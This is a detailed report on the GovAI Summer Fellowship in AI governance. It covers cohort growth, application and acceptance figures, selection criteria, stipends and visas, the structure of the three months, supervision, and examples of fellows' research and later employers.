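# The GovAI Summer Fellowship: structure, cohorts and research projects

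## Where the fellowship came from and how its cohorts grew

The GovAI Summer Fellowship is a paid, full-time programme of about three months for people who are new to AI governance or want to move into it from another field. AI governance is the study and design of the rules, institutions and practices that steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Each fellow works on their own project under a supervisor. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation with offices in London and Washington, DC, hosts the fellowship. The first cohort, in summer 2019, had five fellows. GovAI has since added winter cohorts and a Washington branch, and it calls all these three-month programmes the Seasonal Fellowships. It usually publishes one yearly total for all of them, so separate figures for summer fellows are rare.

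### GovAI and the case for training people

GovAI began at Yale University in 2016 as one of the first groups to work on the policy implications of AI, according to its 2026 job advertisement *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*. Allan Dafoe founded it. By 2018 it was based at the Future of Humanity Institute, a University of Oxford research institute concerned with humanity's long-term prospects, and it published its first research agenda that year. *Centre for the Governance of AI*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives 2018 as the founding date, which fits the Oxford centre but omits the earlier years. In June 2021 GovAI left the university and became a non-profit. Ben Garfinkel, who took over as acting director, wrote in GovAI's review of that year that leaving gave the organisation more flexibility in hiring, fundraising and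 developing programmes. It still depended on a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that handles another group's money and administration, until it set up its own legal entities in the United States and the United Kingdom in 2024.

The organisation aims to inform governments and AI companies through its analysis, and to train people those institutions could employ. The fellowship serves the second aim, along with a one-year visiting position called the Research Scholar programme and a part-time policy course.

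GovAI justifies its training work by arguing that institutions cannot find enough people who understand AI governance. It makes this argument most fully in its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024). During 2023, the British government hosted the first global AI Safety Summit and launched a national AI Safety Institute, the US president ordered federal agencies to start studying and managing a wide range of AI risks, and the European Union prepared to pass its AI Act. According to GovAI, policymakers had suddenly begun paying attention to the subject, felt pressure to act before they had worked out what to do, and were struggling to hire or train experts who could help them. Two years later, in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Garfinkel still described expertise and staffing as scarce, above all in government bodies.

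The supply of people to fill these jobs grows slowly. Garfinkel had remarked in 2021 that many people in the field had made large sacrifices to enter it. They had retrained, moved across the world, dropped promising projects or turned away from better-paid careers. A short, paid placement with a supervisor reduces the sacrifice required. The argument is plausible, but GovAI has a stake in it because it cites the shortage when raising money for training. Its evidence of demand is also mostly its own observation. In 2024, for instance, it reported seeing more openings in AI governance than ever before, but gave no figure.

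### From five fellows to three cohorts a year

The programme started in 2019 as the GovAI Fellowship. GovAI received over 250 applications that year and took five fellows for the summer. Its core team had seven researchers at the time. GovAI planned to run two cohorts in 2020, one in spring and one in summer.

GovAI ended up reporting only one round for 2020, with seven fellows. It put the acceptance rate at around 5%, which implies roughly 140 applications, far fewer than the year before. It did not say in which season the fellows came or why the second cohort was dropped, though the pandemic is an obvious possible reason.

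It is unclear whether any fellows came in 2021. GovAI had expected to open applications in the spring, but its review of the year is largely about the departure from Oxford and mentions no fellowship cohort. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), Garfinkel wrote that applications to the fellowship had grown more than 100-fold in three years. GovAI received 9,700 applications in 2024, so it must have received fewer than 97 in either 2021 or 2022, depending on how one counts the three years. Some people therefore applied that year, but fewer than in 2019.

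By 2022 the fellowship ran in both summer and winter. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022) describes both programmes as lasting three months and aimed at people early in their careers. Together they had twelve fellows that year, so the summer cohort cannot have been much larger than in 2020 and may have been smaller.

The yearly number of fellows then doubled to 24 in 2023 and reached 36 in 2024, one short of GovAI's forecast of 37. The number of places was limited partly by the number of supervisors, since every fellow needs one. GovAI's own research staff is small, so in early 2024 it expected to need more outside supervisors for larger cohorts. A year later it reported that it had found them, and credited the fellows' growing expertise and the quality of their work. Staff time also limits cohort size. In London each research manager keeps the projects of 10 to 15 fellows on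 schedule, so a cohort of 45 needs three or four research managers.

GovAI planned to host just over 60 fellows in 2025 and hosted 81. It ran three cohorts instead of two. Two were in London, starting in January and July, and the third, its first American cohort, started in Washington in October. GovAI's British office had moved from Oxford to London that spring. In 2026 the Washington fellowship moved to the summer, alongside London's, and GovAI tried out an Applied Track in London for projects other than traditional research. By August 2026 it was advertising for staff to run two Washington cohorts a year, in winter and summer, as in London.

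### Fellows and applications by year

The table shows the figures GovAI has published on the programme's size. From 2022 on, they cover all Seasonal Fellows, summer and winter, and from 2025 they include Washington.

| Year | Fellows | Applications | Fellows per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 (summer only) | over 250 | under 2 |
| 2020 | 7 (one round) | about 140, worked back from the acceptance rate | about 5 |
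| 2021 | no cohort reported | no figure | – |
| 2022 | 12 | no figure | – |
| 2023 | 24 | 670 | 3.6 |
| 2024 | 36 | 9,700 | 0.37 |
| 2025 | 81 | 18,000 | 0.45 |
| 2026 | around 100 (planned) | nearly 20,000 a year | about 0.5 |

GovAI published two totals for 2025. In the director's note to the annual report, Garfinkel wrote that a record seventy-four people had taken part in the three-month fellowship, but the chapter on talent development gives a total of 81 Seasonal Fellows, a 125% increase on the previous year. The better figure to use is 81, because it fits the percentages GovAI published. A rise of 125% from 36 gives exactly 81, whereas 74 would be a rise of about 106%. GovAI also described its plan for around 100 fellows in 2026 as an increase of nearly 25%, which is right for a base of 81 and much too low for a base of 74. The smaller number may be an early count or may leave some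 fellows out, but GovAI does not explain it.

Applications rose more than fourteenfold between 2023 and 2024. GovAI took this as a sign of growing interest in the field, and noted that more applicants were now in the middle or later part of their careers and wanted to move over from neighbouring fields. That fits the timing, since governments had visibly taken up AI policy in 2023. But an application takes little effort to send, and a change in how widely GovAI advertised the programme, or in how much the first form asked for, could also have affected the number considerably. The 18,000 applications for 81 places show that many people are willing to join, but the shortage GovAI describes is of people who already have the knowledge and contacts to be useful, which application counts cannot measure.

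The rates in the last column are less precise than their decimals suggest. Each divides the fellows who came in a calendar year by the applications received that year, and the two groups overlap only in part. For example, fellows in the London cohort of January 2025 had to apply before it began, so most of that cohort's applications presumably fall under 2024. The error is largest when applications are rising fast. Dividing the 36 fellows of 2024 by the 670 applications of 2023 gives 5.4 per hundred instead of 0.37, and the true rate for those fellows could lie anywhere between the two. For 2025, dividing by the previous year's applications gives 0.84 instead of 0.45.

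The programme accepted several applicants in every hundred in 2023 and fewer than one in a hundred by 2025, whichever year's applications one uses, so the broad fall is real. But the small recovery from 0.37 to 0.45 could easily be an artefact of which year's applications are used.

GovAI's published acceptance rates are also not fully consistent with its application totals. *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, a GovAI job advertisement from August 2026, lists a rate of 0.5% for London, with cohorts of 40 to 50 people. The equivalent advertisement for Washington lists 0.2%, with cohorts of about 20. These rates imply some 9,000 applications for a London cohort of 45 and 10,000 for a Washington one, or about 28,000 for the three cohorts of 2026. But both advertisements put the yearly total for the whole programme at nearly 20,000. Rounding accounts for some of the gap. People who applied in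 both cities may account for more, if GovAI counted them once in the total and twice in the rates. The rates are best treated as orders of magnitude, at a few places per thousand applications. Washington is probably harder to get into than London.

GovAI has not yet published a final count for 2026. The plan of around 100 fellows looks about right or slightly low, since two London cohorts of 40 to 50 each and one Washington cohort of about 20 would total 100 to 120.

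The figures for summer alone are estimates. The first Washington cohort, in autumn 2025, was smaller than the one that followed it, so it probably had fewer than 20 members. That leaves more than 60 of the year's 81 fellows for the two London cohorts, or a little over 30 each if they were of similar size. The advertised cohort sizes for summer 2026 suggest 40 to 50 fellows in London and about 20 in Washington, which together is at least as many as the Seasonal Fellowships took in all of 2023 and 2024.

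## Applying, selection, pay and place of work

People of any nationality can apply to the London programme from anywhere in the world, and they do not need a degree. Most London fellows join the Research Track, where they each carry out a research project of their choice. In its advertisement for the 2026 round, *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, GovAI set no formal requirements but expected the most promising candidates to have relevant graduate study, research experience, or professional experience in policy or a related area. Fewer than one applicant in a hundred gets a place, so this expectation probably matters more than the lack of formal requirements. Someone without a degree will need other evidence that they can do the work.

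### Who GovAI is looking for

GovAI has widened its description of suitable applicants almost every year. For summer 2023, it invited early-career researchers to apply. *Summer Fellowship 2024* also invited people at any career stage who were new to AI governance, and *Summer Fellowship 2025* explicitly mentioned established professionals. By 2026, the description ranged from people early in their careers to experienced researchers and policy professionals with a track record in a neighbouring field. GovAI saw more mid-career applicants over the same period, which may have prompted the new wording or resulted from it.

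The subjects GovAI lists for applicants have also changed. From 2023 to 2025 it listed eight academic disciplines: political science, public policy, economics, computer science, history, sociology, law and philosophy. For 2026 it kept the first four and replaced the others with biosecurity, cybersecurity, China studies and risk management, which are closer to the specialisms that government departments and AI companies hire for. The list only gives examples, so philosophers and lawyers can still apply, but they would have to explain more of how their subject relates to AI governance. In 2024 and 2025 GovAI also said it particularly wanted more researchers with strong technical backgrounds, but it left this out for 2026.

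### The four criteria

GovAI has judged applicants for research places by the same four criteria, in almost the same words, since at least the 2023 round.

Quality of work means the ability to produce research that is clear, insightful and even-handed. GovAI puts particular weight on strong reasoning and concise writing. Relevant expertise covers any skill or knowledge likely to help with work on AI governance. Judgement is the ability to choose between research directions and to sense which are feasible. Team fit includes openness to feedback, intellectual honesty and rigour, comfort in expressing uncertainty, and a serious interest in using one's career to contribute to AI governance.

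The fourth criterion means that GovAI selects partly on what people intend to do afterwards. An excellent economist who wanted three months in London before returning to unrelated work would meet the first three criteria but fall short on this one. This makes sense for a programme that exists to supply a field with staff, but intentions are hard to verify, and applicants know which answer GovAI prefers.

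Judgement is hard for newcomers to show, since people usually learn which research questions are feasible by trying some and failing. GovAI allows for this by also considering candidates who show potential to develop the four strengths. It does not say how it weighs existing strengths against potential ones, or the four strengths against each other.

GovAI adapted the selection criteria for the non-research Applied Track in London. *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* defines quality of work as performing at the highest level in one's own area of expertise, and relevant expertise as skills useful in non-research roles. Judgement is about choosing between projects, and team fit is unchanged. The dates, pay and selection stages were the same for both tracks.

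### One application through the 2026 round

Applicants for the London Research Track in summer 2026 had to send a written submission by 4 January. GovAI could use it to learn about their background, their reasons for applying and, to some extent, their writing, but not much about how they work under constraints, because applicants can take as much time and get as much help as they like. That help can come from a language model, so a polished application is weaker evidence of good writing than it was in 2023.

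Shortly after applying, selected candidates took an automated assessment of about 20 minutes. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* later described the equivalent test as one of abstract reasoning. Such a test is relevant to one part of the first criterion and gives every candidate the same task. It does not assess writing, knowledge of policy or choice of research questions. Because the test is so short, luck will also decide some results near the pass mark.

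The summer 2025 round had no automated stage. As in 2023 and 2024, candidates went from the written submission to a work test and then an interview. GovAI does not say why it later added an automated test, but the number of applications is a likely reason. Spending five minutes on each of the roughly 9,000 applications for a London cohort would take 750 hours, or nearly 19 weeks of full-time work for one person. An automated test adds almost no work per extra candidate, so it can reduce the pool before staff read applications closely. But it may also remove, before the work test, good writers and experienced officials who do poorly on abstract puzzles.

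Candidates took a paid, remote work test in January. Being paid and working remotely makes it easier for people with jobs or little money to give the test proper time. It is probably the stage closest to the fellowship itself, since GovAI can judge the reasoning, clarity and balance of a piece of work. GovAI does not describe the task publicly, so it is hard to say how much of the judgement criterion it covers. GovAI cannot tell from a short exercise with a set question whether someone can find a good question of their own, or keep a project going for weeks when the first idea fails.

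GovAI planned remote interviews for February. In an interview, staff can challenge a candidate's argument and see whether the candidate defends it, revises it or admits to not knowing, which gives direct evidence of openness to feedback and comfort with uncertainty. But an interview is only one conversation, and candidates can prepare for it. For the winter 2027 round, GovAI added reference checks to the interview stage. A former manager or supervisor has seen how a candidate takes criticism over months, though candidates usually choose referees who like them. GovAI also warned that some candidates might have to undergo background checks or sanctions screening.

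Final decisions were due in March, and the fellowship began on 8 June. Candidates who needed an answer sooner could ask for one but were not guaranteed to get it.

GovAI does not say in its advertisements how many people pass each stage, and it does not report whether high-scoring candidates do better work as fellows. Without such figures, outsiders can check whether the stages as described match the criteria, but not whether GovAI selects the right people through them.

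### Pay, benefits and visas

The table gives the advertised terms of each summer since 2023.

| Summer | Place | Dates | Stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Oxford | three months | amount not stated |
| 2024 | Oxford | June to August | £9,000 |
| 2025 | London | 9 June to 31 August | £11,000 |
| 2026 | London | 8 June to 28 August | £12,000 |
| 2026 | Washington, DC | 8 June to 28 August | $21,000 |
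| 2027 | London | 7 June to 27 August | not in the announcement |
| 2027 | Washington, DC | 7 June to 27 August | not in the announcement |

The dates for 2025 are uncertain. GovAI advertised a start on 9 June but wrote in its annual report that the cohort began in July. The advertised date fits the pattern of the other summers, though the report came out after the fellowship and may reflect a late change of plan.

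The London stipend rose by a third in two years, from £9,000 to £12,000. It first rose to £11,000 with the move from Oxford to London, where rents are higher. The next cohort, in winter 2026, still received £11,000 according to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2026*, so the rise to £12,000 took effect in summer 2026. Over twelve weeks, £12,000 is £1,000 a week, equivalent to £52,000 a year.

GovAI also contributes to the cost of travel to London and provides weekday lunches and a desk in its office. It does not list housing among the benefits, so fellows from elsewhere have to pay for a room out of the stipend. This may leave little money for those who are also keeping a flat or supporting a family at home.

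In its terms for winter 2027, GovAI called the £12,000 a salary instead of a stipend, without explaining the change. This could affect how fellows are taxed, because employers deduct tax from a salary, while the tax on a stipend depends on the arrangement under which it is paid.

GovAI can sponsor a three-month temporary work visa for fellows from abroad. They have to stay for some time in the country where they apply while the authorities process the application, so a candidate who hears back in March and must start in early June cannot plan on travelling freely in between. A foreign fellow offered a job in Britain at the end will need a new basis for staying, because the visa lasts only as long as the fellowship.

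GovAI acknowledges that these terms can deter senior professionals and academics. It can sometimes adjust the terms for candidates with exceptional profiles, who write to the recruitment team with a CV and a short explanation of what they need. The advertisements do not specify which adjustments are possible, but in 2024 GovAI said that fellows could, in exceptional cases, come outside the usual season.

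### From Oxford to King's Cross

Fellows worked in GovAI's Oxford office through summer 2024. In April 2025 GovAI moved its British office to King's Cross in central London, and the 2025 fellows were the first summer cohort to work there. GovAI argued that the new location put it closer to the people it wants to work with, and it has since hosted events and visitors there. Fellows presumably benefit too, since government departments and several AI companies have offices a short journey away.

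The fellowship is currently full-time and in person, and only the selection is done remotely. GovAI described it as "full-time and in-person" in its 2024 terms, and in 2023 it already expected fellows to join the team in Oxford for the full three months.

It is unclear whether GovAI ran any earlier summer remotely. In 2020 the Future of Humanity Institute, which hosted GovAI at the time, held its own separate Summer Research Fellowship online. That programme had 27 fellows and lasted six weeks, according to *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020*. GovAI also had fellows in 2020, but their season is unknown. If they came that summer, they probably worked from home for at least part of it, because they would have joined the same institute during the pandemic. GovAI may have had no cohort in 2021.

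### Washington's terms

The Washington fellowship of summer 2026 ran on the same dates as London's and offered the same lunches, desk and help with travel. The main difference was that only people who already had the right to work in the United States were eligible, and GovAI did not sponsor visas, according to its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*. A foreign researcher interested in American policy could still apply to the London fellowship.

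The stipend was $21,000, up from the $18,000 listed in GovAI's *DC Fellowship 2025/26* for the first Washington round. At $1.35 to the pound, $21,000 is about £15,600, or 30% more than London fellows received. Differences in rent, tax and health costs could offset much of that difference in pay.

The Washington fellowship also had more flexible hours. GovAI was open to part-time fellowships, with pay reduced in proportion, for researchers at Washington think tanks, government staff and other local professionals already doing relevant work. It explicitly welcomed promising undergraduates, and it sought fellows from across the political spectrum as part of its commitment to a bipartisan programme. The four selection criteria were nearly the same as in London, but they covered policy advice as well as research.

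Selection for Washington began later, with a deadline of 1 March, which was practical because nobody had to wait for a visa. GovAI said there were four stages but listed three: a written application, an abstract reasoning assessment, and interviews with reference checks. It may have counted interviews and references separately, or left a stage out of the list. If Washington had no work test, GovAI chose those fellows without seeing work done to its own specification, and had to rely more on interviews and referees.

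### Summer 2027

Applications for summer 2027 closed on 22 November 2026 in both cities. This was six weeks earlier in the cycle than the 2026 deadline for London, and more than three months earlier than the one for Washington. In 2026, an applicant rejected for London in January could still apply to Washington before March, but the shared deadline no longer allows this.

GovAI's announcement for summer 2027 gives the dates and tracks but not the pay. The best guide is the preceding winter round, which starts in January 2027. London fellows in that round receive £12,000, and GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* keeps the $21,000 stipend, the right-to-work rule and the refusal to sponsor visas. London candidates for the winter round applied by 12 July, and GovAI planned work tests for August, interviews for September and decisions for October. The same spacing would put decisions for summer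 2027 in about February, giving foreign fellows roughly a month more than in 2026 to obtain a visa.

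## How the three months are spent

Fellows spend the first two of their twelve weeks choosing a project and the other ten working on it. Seminars, events and career conversations also take up some of this time.

### The first two weeks

GovAI expects its research managers, who run the fellowship day to day, to prepare before the fellows arrive by collecting project ideas from its team and contacts, recruiting supervisors and matching them with fellows. Fellows who have no firm idea of their own can draw on the suggested topics.

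Research Track fellows use the first two weeks to explore the field and settle on a proposal with advice from their supervisor. In 2024 GovAI allowed "the first week or two" for this, and its director, Garfinkel, also advised on the proposals. By 2025 GovAI no longer mentioned him in this role. Cohorts had grown to about thirty people, according to GovAI's 2025 job advertisement *Research Management Associate/Research Manager (Fellowship)*, and he could hardly have advised them all in two weeks while running the organisation.

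Most of the work at this stage is probably narrowing the research question. Someone may arrive wanting to study who should pay when an AI system causes harm, which could take a whole career. In ten weeks, they might work out how one country's courts would treat one kind of harm.

Former GovAI summer fellows seem to have published little about their daily experience. The closest first-hand account is *my reflections on doing a research fellowship*, an EA Forum post about the Pivotal Fellowship, a similar nine-week programme in London. Its author, who had a legal background, wanted to work on the liability of AI companies, particularly in the UK, and spent the first three weeks writing out sub-questions and outlines. They also sent outside experts summaries that took 15 to 20 minutes to read, then discussed the comments with their mentor.

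GovAI's fellows have less time to choose a question, two weeks out of twelve instead of three out of nine. Deciding early leaves more time for research but makes a poor choice more likely, especially for people new to the field. Fellows who continue earlier work have an advantage. In summer 2025 some fellows did this, while others took up entirely new subjects, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025).

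### Independent research with two advisers

GovAI calls the research independent, meaning that fellows choose their own question and do not work as assistants on a supervisor's project. They still get advice in separate weekly meetings with a supervisor and a research manager.

The supervisor is mainly responsible for feedback on the work. The research manager makes sure the fellow sets clear goals and a timetable, and helps with the job search as well as the project. If a fellow were writing about export controls on computer chips, for example, the supervisor might point out that the draft misreads a rule, while the research manager might point out that the fellow has time to write only two of the four chapters in the outline.

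Research managers also comment on research plans and drafts, though GovAI's 2026 advertisements listed research experience as preferred, not required. This can work well enough if the supervisor knows the subject. The Pivotal author's research manager was not an expert on liability law but could tell when the project was going off track. The author described the weekly meetings with the mentor as central to the experience.

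Fellows apparently make the final decision on their proposals, since GovAI describes supervisors as giving "input" on them, not approving them. But a fellow will get weaker feedback on a topic that nobody in GovAI's network knows well, and the output has to address an audience that matters for AI governance.

### What a fellow can finish in ten weeks

For the 2026 Research Track, GovAI listed five kinds of output: a report, white paper, journal article, op-ed or blog post. In 2024 and 2025, it gave only the report, journal article and blog post as examples. White papers and op-eds are both common ways of addressing policymakers.

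A fellow can write a journal article in ten weeks if the question is narrow and the data already exist, but peer review often takes months, so the article will rarely appear before the fellowship ends. Reports and white papers can be just as detailed and avoid that delay. An op-ed is much shorter, but the research must still come first, and editors are more likely to take it while the subject is in the news. A blog post is the quickest to publish and the easiest to correct, so it suits early findings.

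Choosing the form early therefore matters, and research managers advise on both form and topic. The Pivotal author warned against assuming that the result must be an academic paper, and suggested a memo to members of parliament or a manual for policymakers might be more useful. The author finished their paper in the nine weeks, but most of the cohort finished afterwards, and the author wished they had known earlier that this was acceptable.

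GovAI's fellows have three more weeks, but many of them probably also leave with a draft. They then have to finish it without a stipend, in their spare time or in a new job where the employer may want them to work on something else. For a fellow applying for jobs, a short piece finished by late August may be more useful than a long one that needs two more months of work.

### Seminars, drafts and conversations

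All fellows take part in a shared programme alongside their projects. Weekly seminars teach AI governance, which most fellows need because they know one part of it well and little about the rest. An economist may understand labour markets, for instance, but not how companies test models for dangerous capabilities. Workshops cover practical skills. In the question sessions, fellows can ask experts about things that people in the field know but rarely publish, such as which questions a ministry is currently struggling with.

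The programme has become more like a course. In its calls for 2024 and 2025, GovAI mentioned question sessions, research seminars and work-in-progress meetings, and it added skills workshops for 2026. Research managers now write teaching materials and teach some of the sessions, according to GovAI's early 2026 job advertisement, *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*.

GovAI does not seem to have published a list of guest speakers for any recent summer. It held a seminar on AI and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risk at its London office on 31 July 2025, while the summer fellows were working there. According to GovAI, Luca Righetti spoke about forecasting the biological risks of language models, Tegan McCaslin and Tom Reed spoke about standards for grading safety evaluations, and Matthew van der Merwe and John Halstead spoke about which threats besides viruses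 AI companies' safety frameworks should cover. GovAI does not say whether fellows attended, and the seminar may not have been part of their programme.

Fellows criticise each other's drafts in work-in-progress meetings. At Pivotal, three fellows at a time presented their work or circulated a draft, and the others left comments and then discussed it. The author found that these sessions taught them to explain liability law to non-lawyers and to give useful criticism. GovAI's cohorts should be good at this kind of criticism because they have included senior officials, academics, software engineers, lawyers and journalists, so a fellow can quickly find out whether a draft makes sense outside its own discipline. However, at three drafts per meeting, a cohort of 45 would need fifteen meetings to discuss everyone's work once, so GovAI presumably splits the fellows into smaller groups.

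Social events and career conversations make up the rest. GovAI also holds networking happy hours for its Washington fellows. In its 2024 survey of former fellows, GovAI found that professional contacts made through the organisation contributed a great deal to their later careers. Fellows also meet people outside their cohort. For example, the Pivotal fellows travelled to Oxford to meet GovAI's fellows, and one author got more comments on their paper there.

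The parts of the programme compete for time, most of all near the end, when fellows are trying to finish their projects and find their next job. One of the Pivotal author's main regrets was putting off job applications until they had a finished paper, which they thought would make them a stronger candidate. They also wished they had written more on other subjects and asked the people around them for comments. A GovAI fellow could easily make the same mistakes, although the weekly meetings with a research manager should make it harder to forget about the job search.

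### The Applied Track

GovAI said it decided to try the Applied Track because of growing demand for operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and people who work directly with policymakers. It gave no figures, but its own hiring is consistent with this. As of November 2026, it had recently advertised five jobs in hiring, programme management and senior administration, compared with two kinds of research position.

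GovAI invited people with experience in communications, policy, issue advocacy, events, programme management, operations or fundraising, as well as researchers who wanted to change direction. In the call for summer 2026, GovAI let them choose their own projects and gave examples such as organising an event, managing a project to engage policymakers, planning the communications of a new AI safety organisation, and writing policy memos. Applicants had to explain how their project would prepare them for a non-research career. GovAI paired each fellow with a mentor instead of a research supervisor. As on the Research Track, the fellowship consisted of two weeks of exploration and ten of work.

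GovAI now describes fellows as working on projects that it or its partner organisations have pitched (*UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, 2026). In summer 2026, these included projects from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models; the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank; Far.AI, a research non-profit; and the AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford's Martin School. For summer 2027, GovAI also named the Safe AI Forum, which organises international dialogues on AI safety, and two grantmakers that fund GovAI, Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving.

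So at least some fellows in summer 2026 worked on pitched projects, although the call described projects of the fellows' own choice. Both descriptions could be true if fellows chose from a list, or if some brought their own ideas. GovAI has not explained the change, but pitched projects suit this kind of work because a fellow cannot easily practise event management or internal automation without an organisation that needs an event or has processes to automate. A partner also provides a real deadline and perhaps a reference or a job.

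The drawback is that fellows get less practice in deciding what is worth working on. GovAI still judges applicants to the track on their ability to choose between projects, though this matters less if somebody else has already defined the project. The two weeks of exploration are also less useful then, and GovAI left them out of the Applied Track call for winter 2027. However, GovAI still described them as part of both tracks in its August 2026 job advertisement.

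The boundary with the Research Track was unclear at first, since policy memos usually require research. For summer 2027, GovAI advised people who want to do policy research, or present research to policymakers, to choose the Research Track, because researchers on that track do their own policy engagement. GovAI has not published results from the trial, but it evidently considered the track worth keeping, since it has offered the track again for winter and summer 2027.

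### Finding enough supervisors

GovAI has too few researchers to supervise cohorts of the current size comfortably. The research team had 17 members at the end of 2025, and GovAI planned to expand it by 25–50% during 2026, to 21–26 people. With 60 to 70 fellows in London and Washington that summer, even a team of 26 would have had to supervise more than two fellows each on average, on top of their own work. Some Applied Track fellows could have had mentors from outside the research team, which would have reduced the load slightly.

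GovAI has therefore come to rely more on outside supervisors. In 2024 it promised each fellow a primary mentor from its own team, with introductions to other people in its network. By 2025 the supervisor could come from either the team or the network. GovAI also planned new procedures for selecting supervisors and managing fellows for that year's larger cohorts. It had already adjusted the programme after feedback from supervisors and fellows.

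Outside supervisors can know a fellow's subject better than anyone at GovAI and may work at an organisation the fellow would like to join. But they have other employers and deadlines, and GovAI has less control over how much time they give. Good matches can also be hard to find. The Pivotal author had three or four suitable mentors in mind who turned out to be unavailable, and found a mentor only near the start of the programme.

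GovAI has also enlarged the team that runs the fellowship. In early 2024 it had one research manager, Emma Bluemke, who also compiled the newsletter, scheduled internal research events and dealt with contractors, according to *Research Management Associate*, GovAI's advertisement for an assistant to her. During 2025 the talent team grew to four people under Valerie Belu. Two of them, Jannis Hamida and Verena Heusser, joined in July and August to work on the British programmes, when the summer cohort was already under way or just starting.

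Each research manager in London now has 10 to 15 fellows, down from about 15 in early 2026, and each one in Washington has about 10. Half-hour weekly meetings with 15 fellows take up a full working day, so having fewer fellows leaves noticeably more time for reading drafts, talking to supervisors and running events.

It is hard to tell whether supervision has kept its quality as the programme has grown. In both its early 2026 and August 2026 advertisements, GovAI wrote that about 90% of participants were very likely to recommend the fellowship, and that a similar share found it much more valuable for their careers than what they would otherwise have done. These ratings are high, but they also cover the winter fellowships, and GovAI does not publish response rates or separate ratings for supervision. A fellow who liked the cohort and the seminars might recommend the programme even if their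 supervisor was often too busy to meet.

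## What fellows have researched and where they have gone

GovAI has presented its summer fellows' projects in a yearly round-up since at least 2022. Tracing whether those projects were later published and used is harder, because GovAI lists papers by fellows and staff together in its annual reports without saying which began in a fellowship. Two papers that did begin in fellowships came from winter cohorts. The winter programme has the same format, so these papers are a fair guide to what a summer fellow could produce, though summer fellows may have chosen different subjects.

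### Forecasting how many models a law will cover

Some rules apply only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a computer performs. The European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a framework the Biden administration issued shortly before leaving office used a threshold of 10²⁶. Developers train larger models every year, so a fixed threshold covers more of them over time. A regulator that underestimates how many models will be covered may hire too few staff or burden more companies than it intended.

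*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the number of frontier AI models up to 2028. Iyngkarran Kumar led the work as a winter fellow, and Sam Manning is a GovAI researcher who studies the economic effects of AI.

Kumar and Manning first estimated how fast the total computing power used for AI was growing. In a database of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI, the computation spent on training grew 6.3-fold a year between 2017 and 2023. A separate analysis, based on chip production, chip efficiency and data centre construction, suggested 3.4-fold growth. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, giving growth of about 4.1-fold a year. They acknowledged that this weighting was subjective and published results for other weightings. They then assumed that 40% of the total would go into training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026,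 and 30% in the two years after that. The rest would go to running models and to research experiments.

The next step was to divide the training computation among models of different sizes. In the past, each size class had received roughly 8 to 13 times as much computation in total as the class of models a tenth as large. In 2023, for example, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, and nearly all the rest went to the next class down. Dividing a class's total computation by the amount used to train a typical model in it gives a rough count of its models. The largest class received 1.22 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for about eight models of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each.

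In April 2025 there were about 30 publicly available models above the European threshold and two above the American one. The median forecasts for the end of 2028 were 165 models above the European threshold (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above the American one (90% interval 45 to 148). Those median forecasts would mean more than fivefold and about fortyfold growth in under four years.

Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. It would cover a median of only 14 to 16 new models a year throughout the period. The number stays steady largely because the forecast has the largest model and all the others growing in step with total computing power. It therefore depends less on how fast computing power grows than on how many companies can afford to train models near the maximum size.

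The database includes only notable models, so the forecasts are probably too low, especially for models far smaller than the largest. They also differ from the number of models a regulator would oversee. For instance, the AI Act does not apply to a model available only in China, but it may apply to a company that modifies somebody else's model.

GovAI listed the paper among its work to inform regulation based on training computation, but did not say whether any regulator had used the forecasts.

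### The range of subjects

The other winter paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), is conceptual. Jamie Bernardi and four co-authors argued that controlling which AI systems people build and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls hamper beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. According to GovAI's summary, they proposed that society also prepare to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and remedy the damage. For election interference, this could mean deterring people from making fake material, helping voters recognise it and correcting the record afterwards.

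A third winter fellow, who had worked at the Foreign Office and built neural networks at a NASA research centre, studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI. The project appears in the fellow's biography in *2026 AI Policy Fellows* (2026), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that runs its own fellowship.

These three projects required skills as different as statistical forecasting, policy analysis and knowledge of Chinese media. Summer projects are probably just as varied, since GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2023 Wrap Up* (2023) and *Summer Fellowship 2024 Wrap Up* (2024) both describe fellows from various disciplines. GovAI does not appear to have published a round-up for summer 2026 yet.

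Supervisors' interests probably also influence which topics fellows choose. GovAI says its staff and affiliates have expertise in risk management, threat modelling, regulation of the most advanced models, technical governance, AI agents, economics, international cooperation, US–China relations and forecasting.

### Jobs after the fellowship

GovAI names some of the places where former fellows work. The table combines the lists from GovAI's last three annual reports, which cover all Seasonal Fellows.

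| Fellows | Government | Think tanks and other non-profits | Companies and industry bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to early 2024 | UK AI Safety Institute | AI Now Institute, RAND | Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| 2024 | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; EU AI Office; US Department of Commerce | RAND, Future of Life Institute, French Center for AI Safety | Google DeepMind, Frontier Model Forum |
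| 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Foundation for American Innovation, Institute for Law and AI, Safe AI Forum | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Frontier Model Forum |

The listed institutions make or influence decisions about AI, so at least some fellows reach the kind of job the programme is meant to lead to. But GovAI chose the examples and does not say how many fellows went to each place, so the EU AI Office could be on the list because of a single fellow.

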